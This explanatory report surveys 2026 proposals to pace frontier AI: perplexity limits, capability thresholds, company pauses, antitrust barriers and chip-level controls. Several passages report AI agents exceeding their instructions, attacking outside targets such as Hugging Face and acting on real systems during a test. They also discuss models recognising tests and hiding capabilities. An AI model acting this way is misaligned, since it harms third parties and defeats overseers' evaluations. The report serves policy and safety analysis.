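The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance, and superintelligence might provide it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the probability that superintelligence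 kills everyone is *p*, building it gives an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%.

That calculation compares building it now with never building it, but comparing this year with next is more useful. Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so by this measure another year's delay is worthwhile if safety work in that year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models also account for quality of life and for people caring less about the distant future. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes at that point because the risk should fall fastest once researchers can examine the actual system. He also warns that a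 badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on his choice to consider only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety. The result also depends on how fast risk falls during a pause. If MIRI is right that the safety work takes decades, a pause of a few months would achieve little, and the same arithmetic would favour waiting for as long as each year still reduced the risk by a percentage point. The plan also requires somebody to recognise when AI has reached the level of capability at which the pause should begin.

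### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

*Perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, could help with that. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026).

Language models learn in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model reads a huge amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and gets rewards for doing well. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. For a test passage of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

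log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

Researchers also call this quantity the *pretraining loss*, and lower is better. A model that gave the correct token a 50% chance every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code. The table lists the values from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and the typical probability they imply for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

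| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 44% | Big advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
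| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki thinks new abilities have reliably followed each improvement, even though the gaps look small. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the model at about 0.76, they were posting solutions to long-open problems one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027. He doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet.

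Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone for this is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve. Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on the next limit. He did not say where the first limit should be, and three OpenAI employees quickly said the company wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

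A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute cap, which is that it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. It applies however the developer reached the score. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) made this point, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

### Problems with the number

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 76. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, the first model scores 0.76, while the second scores 0.63 and appears to have skipped Pachocki's window. Dividing the total by the number of characters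 instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees said that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that it was discourteous of OpenAI to leave its competitor to explain why the rule needed adjusting.

The test data is a bigger obstacle, because only OpenAI has it. Other companies can't run their models on its private code, and a score on their own code would mean something different. If OpenAI published the test, developers could train on it and improve their scores without improving much else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily build a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The third party would presumably have to keep the contents secret.

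It is also unclear how closely perplexity tracks ability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. OpenAI switched tokenizers in that period and may not have corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model from a certain class of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity. This is a reason not to treat small differences in the score as differences in ability, though it doesn't refute a broad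 correlation across generations of models.

Developers could also make the score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur there. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, or with a change of training method that raises perplexity unintentionally.

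Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. It can't detect progress from reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning.

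A model's loss is an unreliable guide to its capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable model through. The effect on reinforcement learning may matter more for safety. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A rule that shifted more of the industry's effort to reinforcement learning could slow progress and still make models behave worse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another objection from Anthropic, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

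Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses improvements in reasoning, and his proposal mentions "other measurements". Kaplan's objections are therefore strong against a limit on perplexity alone but much weaker against Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the real danger than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure, which is why Pachocki looked for a simpler number.

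Larsen and colleagues support the idea despite its faults. They think it would slow progress, though less effectively than other designs, and that companies could improve the standard once it exists. They want a third party to judge compliance and some limit on the build-up of unused training methods. They also think today's pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, companies could stay within a perplexity limit and still set off the recursive self-improvement that Pachocki and Kaplan want to control.

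### Models that recognise tests

A capability threshold works only if test results reflect what the model can and will do outside the test. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models behaved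 well because they recognised the test, a good result is weak evidence of how they will behave in real use.

Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable than tests of behaviour. A model that hides a skill has to fail convincingly, and testers can train it briefly on the task to bring the skill out. But developers can't be sure that this always works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says, in listing the limitations of its analysis, that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

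In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that analysis for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem for any conditional pause, because reassurance based on the models' limits weakens as they improve, and the pause would then depend on detection methods that METR doubts.

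Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. METR had much better access for its later assessment of research speed, but Anthropic's redactions would make it hard for rival companies or governments to base a shared pause on that assessment.

### Dangers that appear before anyone measures them

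Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). New models score so near the top that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. According to KIberblick's report of their results, the tasks that AI agents complete half the time are doubling in length about every 3.6 months, with length measured by how long the tasks take human experts.

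Evaluators can fall behind at that speed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The finding came nearly four months after the date it concerned, long enough for the task length to double. If a pause had depended on it, developers would have kept training in the meantime.

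Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, a safeguard the company believed it had. An if-then commitment can fail because the developer misses the dangerous capability or because the required safeguard doesn't work.

Vague thresholds make all this worse. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Until February 2026, its next research threshold was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That month, Anthropic raised the threshold and dropped the obligation, and by July it had revised the definition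 again. There may be good reasons for each change, since early definitions were guesses. But a developer that can change a threshold as its models approach it has made a weaker promise than it appears. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, which could make quiet changes harder.

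### Thresholds set too close to the danger

Even a perfect test can come too late if the threshold is very close to the dangerous ability. A better way to choose the threshold is by breakout time, meaning how long it would take to get from the threshold to the dangerous ability. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, limited the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that making enough material for one bomb would take at least a year, which gave other countries time to notice and respond.

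For AI, the threshold should leave enough time to detect a violation, agree on what it means and stop it. If those steps take four, five and three months, the breakout time has to be at least a year. Forecasts of AI progress are much less reliable than calculations about centrifuges, so a cautious designer might aim for three years to be more confident of getting at least one.

A more capable AI model also shortens the warning by helping to build its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. The last fifth of the distance to a dangerous system may take much less time than the fifth before it. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which means every seven or eight months at ninefold growth a year. If AI doubled the pace, developers would have to repeat the tests in less than four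 months, and everyone else would have half as long to react to the results.

A longer breakout time requires an earlier threshold, which removes much of the appeal of a conditional pause. The pause begins while models still look safe, so the evidence for pausing is less persuasive. It probably also lasts longer, because safety researchers have to prepare for abilities they can't yet observe. If someone forecasts that AI will automate its own development within two years, a three-year breakout time puts the threshold below models that companies already sell. Those companies would have to withdraw their best products because of a forecast, and some would refuse unless a government forced them.

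## Voluntary limits agreed among companies

A conditional pause takes effect only if a test gives an alarming result. Companies could also agree, without any law, to slow down in advance by using less compute, leaving more time between models, waiting before a new model helps to build its successor, or moving staff from capabilities to safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each took some of these steps on its own in the second half of 2026, but a limit that all the leading companies observe is still only a proposal.

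### What companies could agree to limit

The most direct pledge is a shared compute cap, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts towards it. Engineers usually estimate that training a language model takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) that the model uses. Running the finished model takes about two. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes

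6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If customers use the model for a trillion tokens a day, serving them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. After 60 days, the company has used as much compute for inference as for the whole training run.

A cap on all research compute, including experiments, requires a company to separate research from serving customers, and AI has made that harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task. This is inference, the same kind of computing used to answer customers, and so is the work of AI agents that write a company's code. A cap that exempted all inference would also exempt the AI assistance that METR thinks caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A better rule would exempt only the compute that outside customers use and count everything the company runs for its own research.

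The company would have to report the figures itself, because only it knows what each job was for, but others could check the total. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, which is MIRI's assumption for an H100. In a year they can do about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The company reports 2 × 10^27 for research, and its customers' bills account for another 3 × 10^27. That leaves 1.3 × 10^27 unexplained, enough for a very large secret training run. The chips may have been idle for some of the year, which an auditor could check using electricity bills and logs of which jobs ran on which chips. Cloud providers could confirm how many chips a developer rented. Research falsely labeled as customer service would be harder to catch. If the company's staff also faked the usage records to match, the total would still add up, and the auditor would depend on spot checks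 or an employee willing to talk.

The companies would also have to agree on how to divide the cap. Suppose the leader uses four units of compute and a rival uses one. A cap of two units each would halve the leader's compute and let the rival double its own. If both halved their compute instead, the leader would keep its fourfold advantage, which the rival has little reason to accept.

A minimum gap between models avoids these accounting problems. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but the dates when training starts and when staff first use the model matter more, and those are private. A company might respond to a longer gap by making each model a larger advance over the last, which would give people less chance to learn from intermediate models.

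A waiting period restricts what the company does with a model after training it. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the wait lasts *w* days and research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then

time lost per model = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the company by seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. If the new model makes research only 20% faster, the 14-day wait delays the company by a little over two days. The wait matters more as a limit on recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models builds the next, a 14-day wait allows no more than 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows no more than four to six. Companies today produce far fewer than 26 generations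 a year, so a 14-day wait would hardly slow them unless self-improvement became extremely fast.

Moving staff from capabilities work to safety research slows progress only if the company is short of people, and AI agents are taking over more of the work staff do. The move does produce more safety research, even if it doesn't slow progress. It is also hard to audit because the same project can advance both safety and capabilities, as training on human ratings did.

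### The July statement and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,386 signatures. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown to begin or commit their employers to anything.

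John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment on the statement that companies should start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, another signatory, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing could work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the accusations that quickly followed: virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics also pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could, in theory, stop itself. That complaint is fair to the executives who signed, but less fair to ordinary employees, who can't stop their company's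 training runs and may have found a public statement the most useful thing they could do.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

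Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
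3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time would have taught researchers very little about today's risks. Current models show the problems clearly enough to be worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

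The proposal doesn't specify how fast is too fast, which is the most important number, or how the companies would share the burden of slowing down. It was also easy for rivals to endorse, as Altman and Musk did, because only the first step involved any commitment, and only Anthropic had taken it.

The government was less enthusiastic. President Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the White House a few days later, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

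### OpenAI stops twice

By then, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models. It first did so in July, after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, Condon writes, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training again. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

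Three days later the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop without a law and without waiting for its rivals. But in each case the company stopped after its agents had caused trouble, and it said it would restart when it was confident enough to do so. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have had no date or test result to rely on.

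Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the subject in a post on 30 November. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they said OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model in much the same way as Anthropic, which had announced a delay a few hours earlier. They also called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before companies pass each one. This resembles a conditional pause, with a series of thresholds instead of one.

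### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that frontier developers agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
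- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirements now but leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

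The accord does not limit speed, so a company could meet all four commitments while training as fast as its chips allow. According to Mascellino, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and nobody outside the company has the power to act on them. No Chinese company signed. The accord is still useful because most kinds of pacing require outside audits, which all the signatories have now accepted in principle. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

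### What Anthropic has done

Amodei announced Anthropic's main voluntary limits on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), together with an outline for legislation. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says that Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. The rule doesn't cover safety research, and Anthropic has to decide which projects count as safety research and which models advance the frontier.

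Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't ready. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. It has also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Deutscher adds that the company plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety.

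Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the LessWrong comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was about to spend the compute on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a fake pause would be so outrageous that somebody inside the company would expose it.

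A delay in pretraining leaves the chips free for reinforcement learning and experiments, unless the company also limits those. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the same pretraining run will be about 13% more effective after a six-week delay. The delay still gives the security team six extra weeks, which was Anthropic's main reason for it.

The table separates what the companies have done from what they have promised or only discussed.

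| Measure | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in frontier training | OpenAI | Stopped in July and again in September |
| Delay to GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Announced on 28 September |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | At work, with first findings public |
| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic | In progress until January at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | In force as an experiment |
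| More than 100 extra engineers on safety | Anthropic | Planned |
| Four layers of control | Six signatories of the accord | Promised |
| 60- to 90-day wait | None | Amodei recommends it |
| Shared compute cap | None | No public agreement |

In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's record by saying that it held back its Mythos model for four months earlier in the year for safety reasons. If so, the company has already delayed a release for longer than the training delay it has now announced. Delaying a release costs revenue, but the company can still use the model for its own research.

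### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether Anthropic kept its 14-day wait, which a satellite can't show. The evaluator could find out from the logs when staff first used the new model for capabilities research, and could ask them about it. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models.

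If companies let evaluators in voluntarily, this could replace some of the coercive inspections in MIRI's treaty. An evaluator who worked inside several companies might also help prevent false alarms by telling each company whether the others had kept their pledges, without revealing any secrets.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. In the United States, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at the largest national banks, where they can inspect the books year-round. But these examiners have legal powers that Anthropic's evaluators lack. A bank can't send them away, and the regulator can fine the bank or order it to change its practices.

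Even supervisors with legal powers sometimes fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. An AI evaluator who finds that a company has broken its pledge will be in an even weaker position, unless they can at least publish the finding.

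Anthropic has begun to put the idea into practice. In September it promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October it agreed to METR's assessment of its research speed, which METR published in November. Few companies would volunteer such findings about themselves, but because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders still have to take much on trust. The accord requires less of the other signatories, since an outside auditor could meet its terms with occasional visits.

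### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output regardless of any benefits, and they judge most other agreements by their effect on competition. A shared compute cap looks like a limit on output. Customers would get better models later than if the companies had kept competing, and a formula for dividing the cap would resemble a cartel's quotas.

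Good intentions may not protect a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An even closer parallel to AI is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled. A pacing agreement would delay a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology, which is a large moral difference, but it would also limit competition to innovate.

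On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks hard to prove if it rests only on public statements. Companies may act alike without having agreed to, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules, as the July statement did. But the suit shows that a signed compute cap would invite similar lawsuits.

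A company can legally slow down alone, but its rivals may then overtake it. Promising to slow down only as long as the others do would reduce that risk, but such a promise is much more like an illegal agreement. Outside checks would make the promise more credible, but would also give a plaintiff better evidence that it existed.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. They may have had different activities in mind. A company needs no waiver to pause its own training, improve its security or let evaluators in, and competitors can probably discuss technical safety standards at modest legal risk. A joint limit on how fast they advance is much riskier. The accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but the president's approval does not protect them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that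 oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by saying government officials had gone along with it.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it would not challenge a particular agreement, although private parties could still sue. The government could also sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. All three routes need the government's help, and the president has said that he won't slow AI development.

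Companies can also copy each other without agreeing to anything, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that other companies then become much more interested in it. This is probably the safest way for a voluntary limit to spread under antitrust law. His evidence comes from his own hiring experience, though, and most practices that attract recruits are a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. OpenAI announced a similar delay on the same day as Anthropic, which is more encouraging, but it may have decided independently, because it had been having its own safety problems since the summer.

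### Who should set the pace?

Even if voluntary limits work, companies may not be the right ones to choose them. They earn money by moving quickly, while much of the risk falls on people who have no say. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its new shareholders will expect a return. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the information it needed to slow down earlier and chose not to.

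Sacks views self-regulation more favourably, and said after the signing of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The best argument for his view is that companies can act quickly. OpenAI stopped training within hours of disclosing its agents' behaviour, and no regulator could have investigated and issued an order that fast. Companies also know their systems better than any agency does. These are reasons to let companies stop themselves quickly, but not to let them decide alone when to start again.

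Amodei accepts much of the criticism. His September essay says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he wants governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators too. He presents Anthropic's limits as first steps towards rules that would bind everyone. This answers the charge that he wants companies left to regulate themselves, but a critic can still ask why Anthropic doesn't stop until those rules exist.

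One of the commenters on StanislavKrym's post defends that choice with rough numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it first, and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. Then stopping alone is a bad bet. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being first, for instance, staying in the race gives

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

compared with 60% if it leaves. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race itself more dangerous. If competing with Anthropic leads the other companies to cut corners and lowers everyone's chances by more than five percentage points, the advantage disappears. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but believes that Anthropic's influence on other companies makes up for it. Any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation and decide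 to keep going.

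## Limits built into AI chips

A company that joins a shared cap on computing power has to trust its rivals' figures, or an auditor those rivals chose to let in. Some of the checking could be built into the chips. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and only a few companies make the best ones. A manufacturer could add circuits or firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) that record where the chip is and how much work it has done, or that slow it down when its owner lacks permission to continue.

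In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them. Some, such as cloud companies' billing records, need no change to the chip. *Currently deployable* mechanisms exist as products or functional prototypes, and *near-term* ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that *require R&D* are plausible but have no working prototype. *Speculative* ones are ideas without a clear way to build them. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so a chipmaker or an intelligence agency may be further along.

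| Mechanism | What it measures or blocks | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D if it has to resist tampering |
| Usage metering | How many operations a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Signed proof of what was run | Which program or training run used the chips | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licence | Full-speed use without renewed permission | Requires R&D |
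| Limit on linking chips | Clusters large enough for frontier training | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Whatever the agreed rules specify | Requires R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms such as metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work started now, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

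### How the mechanisms work

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Suppose a chip's owner has registered it in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most about 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer.

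Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one warehouse from the next. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device at the registered address and answer from there.

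Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but its engineers designed them for debugging, and owners can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point and the easiest to cheat. A more secure design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few if each block must also resist attackers who can infer its secrets from its power use. A meter also can't show whether the operations were for training or for answering customers.

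There are two main ways to get signed proof of what the chips ran. In the first, a sealed-off part of the processor, called a *trusted execution environment*, signs a statement that a particular program ran unaltered, without revealing the model or its data. The H100 has one, but Ansari reports that the technology did not yet work across many chips at once. Intel's version for ordinary processors also has a long history of security holes. In the second, the developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the run and checks that the results match. This requires a computer that both sides trust, and researchers have yet to make the method secure and efficient enough for a frontier run.

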